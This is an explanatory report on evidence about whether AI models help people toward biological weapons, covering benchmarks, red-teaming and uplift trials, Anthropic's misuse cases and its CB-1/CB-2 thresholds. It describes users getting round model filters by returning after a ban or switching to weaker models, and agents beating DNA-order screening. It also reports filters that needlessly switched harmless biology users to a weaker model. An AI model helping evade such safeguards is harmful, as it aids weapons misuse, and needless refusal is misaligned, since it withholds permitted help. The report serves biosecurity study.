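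A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The best-known one in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories. In a much-quoted result from this test, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this comparison holds even within the experts' own specialities.

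The experts' average score on the test was only 22%, largely because the marking is strict. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time would get

0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24,

or 24% of the questions, fully right. The experts also had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. They could look things up but could not ask a colleague, which is what a virologist with a failed experiment would normally do. So the result is good evidence that o3 knew a great deal of practical virology, but it exaggerates how far real experts fall behind.

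*BioTIER* (2026), a paper about which biology requests models should refuse, describes the virology test as a step closer to the laboratory than general science exams. In *ABC-Bench*, a newer benchmark that is closer still to laboratory work, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three computer tasks: writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments that fit together, and getting past the screening of DNA orders. Every agent they tested beat the median expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, a robot running scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences. A model that can direct a robot reduces the need for manual laboratory skill, though someone still has to own and supply the robot.

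Questions from public benchmarks can also appear online, where human test-takers may find them and models may see them in training. Some of the volunteers in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two of the tests this way, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. Private test sets, such as the UK institute's, avoid this problem, but outsiders can't scrutinize them.

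### Red-teaming and the studies of 2024

In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from a model. A success proves that the model can provide the help, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since someone else might find a way. A success also doesn't show that a novice would have managed it, because an expert knows what to ask for and can tell a good answer from a bad one.

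In a 2024 red-teaming experiment by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, 15 small teams planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had a language model and the internet, while others had only the internet. The plans made with AI were not significantly better. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, gives the p-value as 0.64. This means that if the models had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still have appeared 64% of the time. With 15 teams, though, RAND could have detected only a very large effect.

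OpenAI ran its own study that year with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Participants with GPT-4 and the internet did slightly better at planning tasks than those with the internet alone. Their accuracy was higher by 0.88 points out of ten among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic also found no significant uplift when it tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in three groups.

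These results supported the 2024 international report's finding that there was no clear evidence of uplift, though even at the time they were better evidence against an enormous effect than for no effect. They are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

### Trials on paper and on a computer

In May 2025, Anthropic reported the first trial in which AI access clearly helped participants. Volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or a version of Claude without the usual safeguards. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for the internet group. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier trials of this kind for their tiny samples, sometimes only eight to ten people.

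A larger trial followed in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues, from the AI data company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities, gave 57 novices hard biology problems from eight benchmarks. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and they alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it. Participants working with AI could use several leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

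Novices with AI were reported to be "4.16× more accurate". This figure is an odds ratio, like the UK institute's 4.7 for writing protocols, and it is larger than the proportional increase in accuracy. After adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. That is still a big improvement, and the odds ratio's confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 excludes a small one.

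On the virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the three other benchmarks with expert scores. The comparison is a bit unfair to the experts, since the novices had plenty of time and AI. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices' judgment sometimes lowered their scores.

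AI did not help on one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology design problem on which the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so no one had to find the right source, a task AI does well. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this exception is weak evidence.

The finding that 89.6% of participants had no trouble with safeguards is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers counted everyone who gave no sign of difficulty. That would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it.

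The newest trial is very small. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the US developer Reflection, describes how novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Experts listed 14 things a workable plan should contain. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

Reflection compared its model with another AI model, Kimi K3, and not with the internet. This is a sensible way to ask whether one more release makes matters worse, but it can hide a gradual rise. If each of ten successive models helped novices 10% more than the one before, every developer could report a small difference from its predecessor. Together, the ten steps would multiply the help by

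1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial that is by far the strongest public evidence on laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that Bengio and colleagues mentioned, helped fund the trial.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

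The tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods, and let them try as often as they liked. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

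The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three central tasks, which were cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

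The interval is wide because so few participants succeeded. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13, or 17%, for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculated that their study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial's researchers had expected many more successes when they chose its size. So had the experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey, who predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the sequence. The experts overestimated both the novices and the AI, and the forecast for the AI group was five times too high. Expert judgment about AI and biology has rarely been tested against an outcome.

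The other results lean towards a modest benefit:

- In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference just missed significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session it was 80% against 63%, which was significant (P = 0.025).
- The AI group completed cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.
- More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
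- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks put the AI group's success on a typical task at 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Each of these results needs some caution. The tests of success rates were one-sided, so they looked only for a benefit from AI, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. The results for the 22 steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. The researchers chose the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished. Still, the results mostly point the same way, and it is more accurate to say that the models of mid-2025 probably gave some uplift, but probably not a lot, than to say they gave none.

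Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image, although they could have shown a model photographs of their cells. People who used AI more did not do better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

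The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. It supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the separate tasks into one continuous process. But a determined attacker might have more than the trial's eight weeks and could get help from other people.

### Why do the trials disagree?

| Trial | People | Task | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
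| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Attack plan | Internet | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Planning questions | Internet | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Acquisition plan | Internet | Scores about 2.5 times as high |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory work | Controlled trial | No evidence of uplift |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory work | Internet | No significant uplift in the main outcome |
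| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 | Computer problems | Internet | Accuracy from about 5% to over 17% |
| Reflection, 2026 | Small groups | Plan to reconstruct a virus | Kimi K3 | Not significant |

The clearest pattern is that AI helps much more with written work than with laboratory work. Anthropic found both results in the same year, although eight people are far too few to prove a lack of uplift in the laboratory. The trials by Zhang and by Hong make a better comparison, since both tested novices with much the same generation of models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from them that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. A likely reason is that a chatbot can more or less write a plan itself, whereas in a laboratory the user has to carry out the advice and notice when it is wrong.

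Sample size explains some of the remaining differences between the trials' results. Small trials can miss real effects, and they tend to exaggerate the effects they do find, because only a large difference can reach statistical significance in a small sample. This is a reason to doubt both the early null results and the exact size of the effect Anthropic found.

The age of the models also matters. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 a year later, so better models may account for much of the change in planning results. For laboratory work, there is now some direct evidence. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the chat transcripts from the 153-person trial and found that the mid-2025 models had frequently given wrong advice. For example, one model recommended the wrong DNA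 fragments and the wrong assembly method, while a 2026 model got both right.

This changes how to interpret the trial, because newer models could make a real difference if bad advice often caused the novices to fail, but would not help much if they failed only because they lacked manual skill. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models produced many incorrect sequences for the DNA assembly task, and that people with AI requested the right materials no more often than people without it. Rodriguez and colleagues measured the quality of the advice. Nobody has yet repeated the whole trial with 2026 models, so it is unknown how many more people would finish.

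The volunteers' backgrounds may also matter. The review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in cell culture, but nearly all the participants were beginners, so the trial had little chance of detecting it.

### Surveys of biological AI tools

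Trials with chatbots provide little evidence about specialised design tools. The 2026 international report's assessment of these tools relies partly on two surveys of what is available. One, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those are fully open source.

The second figure fits a small sample, eight tools out of 13. It is also partly a product of the method. According to Bengio and colleagues, the rating depended on how easily people can get a tool as well as on its dangerous capabilities. Openness therefore helps a tool qualify as having high misuse potential, which helps explain why most of the tools in that group are open.

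The other survey, by the research group Epoch AI, found safeguards on only 3% of 375 tools, or about 11. This is good evidence that developers rarely add safeguards, but not that the other 97% of tools need them, because many biological tools have little potential for harm.

### What Anthropic saw its users doing

All of this evidence is about what people could do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is a rare public account of what some people actually did. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published such evidence.

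Three of the cases involved research on viruses. In one, a service reselling access to AI models worked for virologists, and a grant application proposed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the original requests, but the operator returned within days of being banned, and Claude later helped edit some of the project's documents. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because the filters on stronger models blocked this work, the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help.

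In the third virus case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The other two cases concerned venoms and toxins. The filters mostly let that work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that state-linked actors of concern were doing significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses, not as evidence of imminent biological threats made worse by Claude. The users were working scientists, and the company did not allege that they intended harm. Studies of how a virus becomes more dangerous can also help people make vaccines or spot a natural outbreak early.

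Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published facts do not establish that the users were developing weapons, and Weber's quoted remarks do not explain why he was more certain than Anthropic, which investigated them.

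All five cases involve trained scientists, most with some link to a state, and none involves a novice or a terrorist. In the long-running debate over who gains from AI, this fits the view that it mainly helps people who already have expertise. But the sample is skewed, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and experts on a state-supported project leave more evidence than an amateur who asks a few questions. People who use open models on their own computers would not appear in the sample.

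The closest figure to a denominator comes from a 30-day check of activity linked to what the company calls adversarial state institutions. The check found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The report gives no similar figure for private individuals.

Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn what people intend, which a company can't. An informant or an intercepted message may reveal that a laboratory's "vaccine" project has another purpose. But biological programmes are hard to assess from outside. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If an agency had questioned one of them, the researcher might have given a completely misleading answer without knowing it.

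Classified evidence probably matters a great deal to the UK's assessments and to statements like the MI5 chief's. Readers without access to that evidence can't tell how much it matters, because an official who has seen an intercepted plot could use the same wording as one who has only read the published trials.

### How much of the evidence comes from AI companies?

In the 2026 international report, an asterisk on a reference means that a for-profit AI company published the work or that more than half of its authors are affiliated with one. In the section on biological and chemical risks, 18 of the 81 different references (22%) have an asterisk.

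That sounds modest, but the marked sources support some of the most important claims:

| Claim in the biological section | Sources with an asterisk |
| --- | --- |
| AI can give detailed instructions and troubleshoot laboratory errors | 5 of 7 |
| Models approach or exceed experts on benchmarks (the main chart) | 4 of 4 |
| Results of the uplift studies it describes | 2 of 3, including the only positive one |
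| AI may give substantially more help than the internet | 2 of 3 |

Many of the unmarked references concern defences, biological tools or general scientific uses of AI.

Without the marked sources, the claim that models know a lot of practical biology would still have support, because independent researchers produced the virology test. The claim that AI helps people substantially more than the internet does would rest on that test alone, and no novices took part in it. The trial by Zhang and colleagues has since provided some of the missing evidence, for computer work.

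The asterisk also misses some connections. The papers on two biological tools, AlphaFold 2 and AlphaMissense, have no asterisk, although Google DeepMind staff wrote nearly all of both. The Frontier Model Forum's documents have none either, because the Forum is an industry association and not itself an AI company. The asterisk also doesn't cover funding. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board of the 153-person trial. The board advised on the design and authorised publication.

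There is little sign that the trial's funding affected its result. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and the analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. They report that the funders had no authority over the design. These precautions make it hard to bias the result, although AI companies might welcome it.

Companies have reasons both to understate and to overstate the risk. They can release a model more easily if they find that it provides little uplift, but reporting great danger advertises the model's power and can justify restricting access to it. Their evidence therefore needs close scrutiny, though rejecting it would discard much of what is known, because only the developers can test a model before release and with its safeguards removed.

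The evidence is concentrated in SecureBio as well as in companies. SecureBio staff helped create the virology test and ABC-Bench, took part in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, and re-examined the transcripts from the laboratory trial. Their work is specific and open to challenge, but when an official report cites several such studies, the studies may be less independent of each other than a reader would assume.

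### What researchers cannot test or publish

Because of legal limits, researchers use proxy tasks and leave out the steps that would require controlled materials. As a result, nobody has published a measurement of how much AI helps people get those materials, although official reports often name getting them as a main barrier.

Publishing can also create an information hazard, the specialist term for true information that could help someone do harm. A detailed report on which steps a chatbot makes easier would interest attackers as well as governments. Zhang and colleagues point out that publishing even the general finding is risky, because the news that AI helps novices might encourage one to try. They published it anyway, without operational details, arguing that hiding it would leave governments unprepared.

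These restrictions may bias the public record. A finding that a model did not help is safe to publish in full, but a finding that it helped with specific steps may have to stay private. If so, the published studies would make AI look less dangerous than the unpublished ones do. Outsiders cannot check whether this is the case. Withheld results are not necessarily alarming, since a company might also withhold a result to protect trade secrets.

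Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its five cases, partly to protect people it did not accuse of anything. Outside biologists therefore can't look up the laboratories' other work to judge for themselves what the research was for.

### Too weak for alarm, or too old for comfort?

Some researchers think the evidence does not justify much alarm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2025 paper by Peppin and colleagues that the international report cites, found the existing studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner draws on long experience in biodefence to examine the gap between what the tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

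The opposite complaint is that reassuring test results apply to models that are no longer the best. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer say this of its current models.

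Jia, Bostock and Mak also doubt the reassurance in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they and their SecureBio colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience to stop novices. The 153-person trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group taught themselves cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But fewer than one in 14 completed the three central tasks, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle over eight weeks.

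The sceptics and their critics mostly object to different inferences. The sceptics are right that no public study shows a novice making anything dangerous with AI's help, and that a high benchmark score can't substitute for such a study. Their critics are right that a trial of 2025 models can't show that 2026 models are harmless. An official writing in late 2026 would be relying on trials of older models to claim that AI gives novices little practical help, or on written tests to claim that it gives them a lot.

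A new laboratory trial would help more than another benchmark. It would need more participants or easier tasks than the last one, so that enough people succeed for a difference to show, and its results would have to be available quickly. By November 2026, Reflection had begun laboratory trials for its more capable models, but the trials were still at an early stage.

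## Does what a model can do show how likely an attack is?

Suppose a test shows that an AI model can explain why a virus culture failed. That makes an attack more likely only if several other things are true as well:

1. Someone wants to kill or injure large numbers of people.
2. That person chooses a biological weapon over a gun, a vehicle or a bomb.
3. They can get the model, and it answers them.
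4. What holds them back is knowledge that the model can supply.
5. They overcome every other obstacle, including materials, equipment, laboratory work and the police.

Published tests cover little of this list. Even uplift trials don't measure how many people would attempt a task unprompted, because researchers tell the volunteers what to attempt.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) describe a "biorisk chain" that runs from a harmful intention to an idea, to data such as a genome, to a live organism, then to testing and release. Getting information is usually an early step. They knew of no study that linked better information from a chatbot to success at the later steps. The laboratory trial with 153 novices has since tested part of that link, using harmless materials.

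An attacker must also choose biology over other weapons, and most of the attackers on record as using AI in 2025 chose explosives. Nathan Paxton points out in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* that biological weapons can be cheap and devastating but are also slow and unpredictable. A state's interest in them depends on its wider aims, such as security, prestige or the survival of its regime, and can change when those aims do.

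Access matters too, because the model people misuse is not necessarily the most capable one. Across all fields, only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) involved the company's strongest class of models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore ranks AI capabilities by what they can do, how accessible they are and how bad the consequences could be.

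### The same uplift in two countries

How much an AI model raises the likelihood of an attack depends on which obstacle is stopping people. In an invented example, two countries each have 20 people who want to carry out a biological attack this year. In both, an AI model raises an untrained person's chance of writing a workable plan from 10% to 30%, and a trained person's from 90% to 95%.

In the first country, the main obstacle is knowledge. All 20 people are untrained, and anyone with a workable plan has a 5% chance of carrying it out. The chance of at least one successful attack is

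without AI: 1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

with AI: 1 − (1 − 0.30 × 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 26%.

In the second country, the main obstacle is laboratory skill. Nineteen of the people are untrained, and even with a workable plan each has only one chance in 10,000 of carrying it out. The other is a biologist, whose chance is 10%. Nearly all the danger comes from the biologist:

without AI: 0.90 × 0.10 = 9.0%

with AI: 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%.

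Adding the other 19 people brings the second figure to 9.6%.

A trial with untrained volunteers would find the same threefold uplift in both countries, but the chance of an attack nearly triples in the first and hardly changes in the second. If nobody in either country wanted to carry out an attack, the chance would be zero in both, with or without AI. These figures are deliberately high to make the arithmetic easy to see, but a real official who has only the trial result also cannot tell whether AI has nearly tripled the chance of an attack or hardly changed it.

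### What "could not rule out" means

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. They include filters that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous help, and better protection against theft of the model. The company had promised these safeguards for any model that could give substantial help with CBRN weapons to people with only a basic scientific or technical education. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule out that the model needed the safeguards.

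According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model gets the stronger safeguards if it reaches the capability threshold, or if the company has not yet shown that the model is sufficiently far below it.

The figures show how close the case was. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic gave the result that would have counted as crossing the line in its planning trial, which was an uplift of 2.8 times. The internet group had scored 25%, so the group with Claude needed

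2.8 × 25% = 70%.

It scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. This was below the threshold, but the margin of error extended above it. Every participant also made critical mistakes.

The timing of the decision is weaker evidence about the test results than it seems. After releasing its previous model, Anthropic had already decided to put the new safeguards on the next one, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready and to start learning from using them.

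In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks online, as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level that the company sets below its threshold for CBRN uplift.

The 2026 international report combined these decisions into one sentence, saying that "multiple AI companies" could not rule out through testing that their models would give novices meaningful help. The sentence is accurate, but a reader who does not know the companies' rules could think that several companies had found the same danger, when they had made decisions under uncertainty. Their evidence was also less independent than "multiple" suggests. Peppin and colleagues note that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was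 involved in three of the four early studies they reviewed, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024 and later graded the plans in Anthropic's Opus 4 trial.

How much should "could not rule out" change anyone's mind? Suppose officials start by thinking there is a 20% chance that a model has the dangerous ability. If it does, testers will fail to rule it out 90% of the time. If it does not, they will still fail 60% of the time, because the tests are imprecise. After hearing that the testers could not rule it out, officials should put the chance at

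(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27,

or 27%, which is a small change. A company that had run no tests at all could truthfully use the same words, and then the estimate should stay at 20%.

The comparison with the previous model was more informative. Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and some of its outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. This is evidence that Opus 4 was more capable, but not that it was capable enough to require ASL-3.

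A 27% chance can still justify the safeguards, because Anthropic could remove them if later tests showed that the model did not need them, but nobody can reverse an attack. Similarly, experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that tacit knowledge and variable biological data made uplift hard to measure, but many were confident that the risk could still be meaningfully reduced.

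Precaution has a downside, mostly for people with harmless questions. When a biology question triggered the filters on Claude Fable 5, the system switched the user to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, which means the company judged most of the earlier ones unnecessary.

### Anthropic's thresholds by late 2026

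For known weapons, Anthropic no longer says only that it "could not rule out" a dangerous capability. It now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In September 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities, meaning that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". The company is less sure about CB-2. The CB-1 judgment is still about capability, not the likelihood of an attack.

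| Model | Date | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out (under an earlier, similar threshold) | Did not need the next level of safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Crossed | Not crossed, held "with some uncertainty" |
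| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as crossed | Treated as not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Crossed by its predecessor | Not crossed |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bases its judgment of Opus 5.5 mostly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept the latter below CB-2.

The table does not show a change in the CB-2 threshold itself, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the policy changes since February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In June, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly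 uplift well-resourced threat actors", so its models may well have crossed the old threshold.

The new wording is arguably better, because the threshold now concerns rare expert talent, which Anthropic believes is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. But someone who reads only "CB-2 not crossed" in successive documents would not know that the threshold had changed.

Some of the evidence on Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), came from exercises with harmless scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 people in the virus scenario thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. However, the model repeatedly overestimated how novel its ideas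 were. Although it saved people a lot of time, their work probably would not have succeeded, since no submission to date had scored above three out of ten for feasibility.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross CB-2, but wants Anthropic to explain what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that this kind of testing would catch a sudden improvement in advance. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also accepts the company's conclusion on the earlier model but criticizes how the company reached it. The judgment may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and no third party appears to have checked it. On one automated design task, the human participants may have had two to ten times the model's resources, which would make the model look weaker than it is.

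Even a perfect capability test would not determine the level of risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical organisations have to apply for Mythos. The products carry different risks because different people can get different answers from the same model.

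In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It then found that its biology filters had not run on its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web reports that the company now rates the February risk as "low". The rating changed because the company had been wrong about who could use its models without filters, although the models were no more capable than before.

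### The case for watching capability

Researchers can measure a model's capability before its release, but a user's intent is often hidden until they act on it. A virologist planning a vaccine and one planning a weapon may ask a chatbot the same questions. Paxton argues that using a dual-use tool reveals almost nothing about the user's purpose. Anthropic tried to infer purpose from clues such as the pathogen, the institution's credibility and attempts to hide the user's identity, but did not accuse the scientists in its five cases of intending harm.

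Waiting for attacks would also be a dangerous way to learn how likely they are. Anthropic acknowledged in February that terrorists had rarely used chemical or biological weapons and had caused limited casualties when they did. It argued that even a modest increase in the risk should be a high priority, because a pandemic could do enormous damage and there might be no early warning. When it wrote that AI "could materially increase the likelihood" of attacks, it cited Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which discusses converting capability tests into risk assessments.

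*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a system for reporting dangerous abilities to government as soon as someone finds them. In its hypothetical biological example, researchers discover before releasing a design tool that it can propose new viruses, and they expect many others to be able to build a similar tool within six to twelve months. Officials who waited for evidence of a plot before acting could lose most of that time.

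The best argument, though, is about numbers of people. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials to make a dangerous pathogen. Suppose that one person in a million would use that ability to attack. Among 30,000 people, the expected number of attackers is

30,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.03.

If AI gave the same ability to 3 million people, the expected number would rise a hundredfold, to three, without anyone becoming more violent. AI might also interest more people in biology by making it look feasible, which would raise the number further.

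The main obstacle to an attack can also change. In the second invented country, the plan-writing model barely mattered because untrained people could not do the laboratory work. If a later model raised their chance of carrying out a plan from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of an attack would rise from 9.6% to about 14.5%. A government that had dismissed the first model could be unprepared for this increase.

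### The case against reading it as a threat assessment

The figure of 30,000 also supports the sceptics. If that many people already have the ability and almost none has used it, then trained people mostly lack motive, which a better chatbot doesn't supply. The hundredfold increase would require AI to give untrained people the whole ability, including the laboratory work and access to materials. No published trial has shown anything close to that. In the 153-person trial, AI made no clear difference to how many novices completed the central tasks.

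The failure of Anthropic's biology filters was an accidental test of what happens when many people have unfiltered access. Roughly 50,000 contractors had about 133 million exchanges without the filters, and many of the firms that hired them could not have screened out a would-be attacker. Anthropic later used a Claude model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

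This is some evidence that harmful intent is rare, but not much. If one person in 100,000 would misuse such access, the chance of finding nobody among 50,000 is

0.99999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

So even at that rate, which would be alarming in a service with a billion users, the most likely result was for the search to find nothing. Most contractors probably also didn't know the filters were off.

Treating capability findings as threat assessments can do harm as well. Anthropic withholds details of the attacks it worries about most to avoid making attempts more likely, and prominent warnings could also encourage attempts. Paxton worries that if American leaders describe AI as immensely powerful and try to keep China from benefiting, China may start to suspect American intentions in biology too, and respond to what it fears rather than to what any model can do.

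The same inference can also be falsely reassuring. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because they provided no information beyond what was on the internet. The commission, too, inferred the risk directly from what models could do. Its premise was about the models of the time and soon went out of date. A conclusion based on attackers' motives or access to materials might have lasted longer.

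On present evidence, monitoring what models can do is justified as a basis for safeguards, which have to be in place before anyone knows who will misuse a model. But a model's capability does not establish how likely an attack is, and the sceptics are right to object when officials treat it as if it did.

### Warning signs

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), Raj Panjabi wants governments to agree in advance on what would count as a warning and how they would respond. He recalls a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already decided that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found nothing unusual, and did not alert the President.

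Panjabi proposes three signs for AI and biology:

| Warning sign | Action | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgment | Independent testing of models before release | The novices who grew cells with AI's help in 2025 might already count |
| Someone orders an AI-generated "sequence of concern" from a DNA company or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools | Without tracing, nobody may know that AI designed the sequence |
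| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | More screening by DNA companies, cloud laboratories and makers of desktop DNA synthesisers | "Substantially" has no number |

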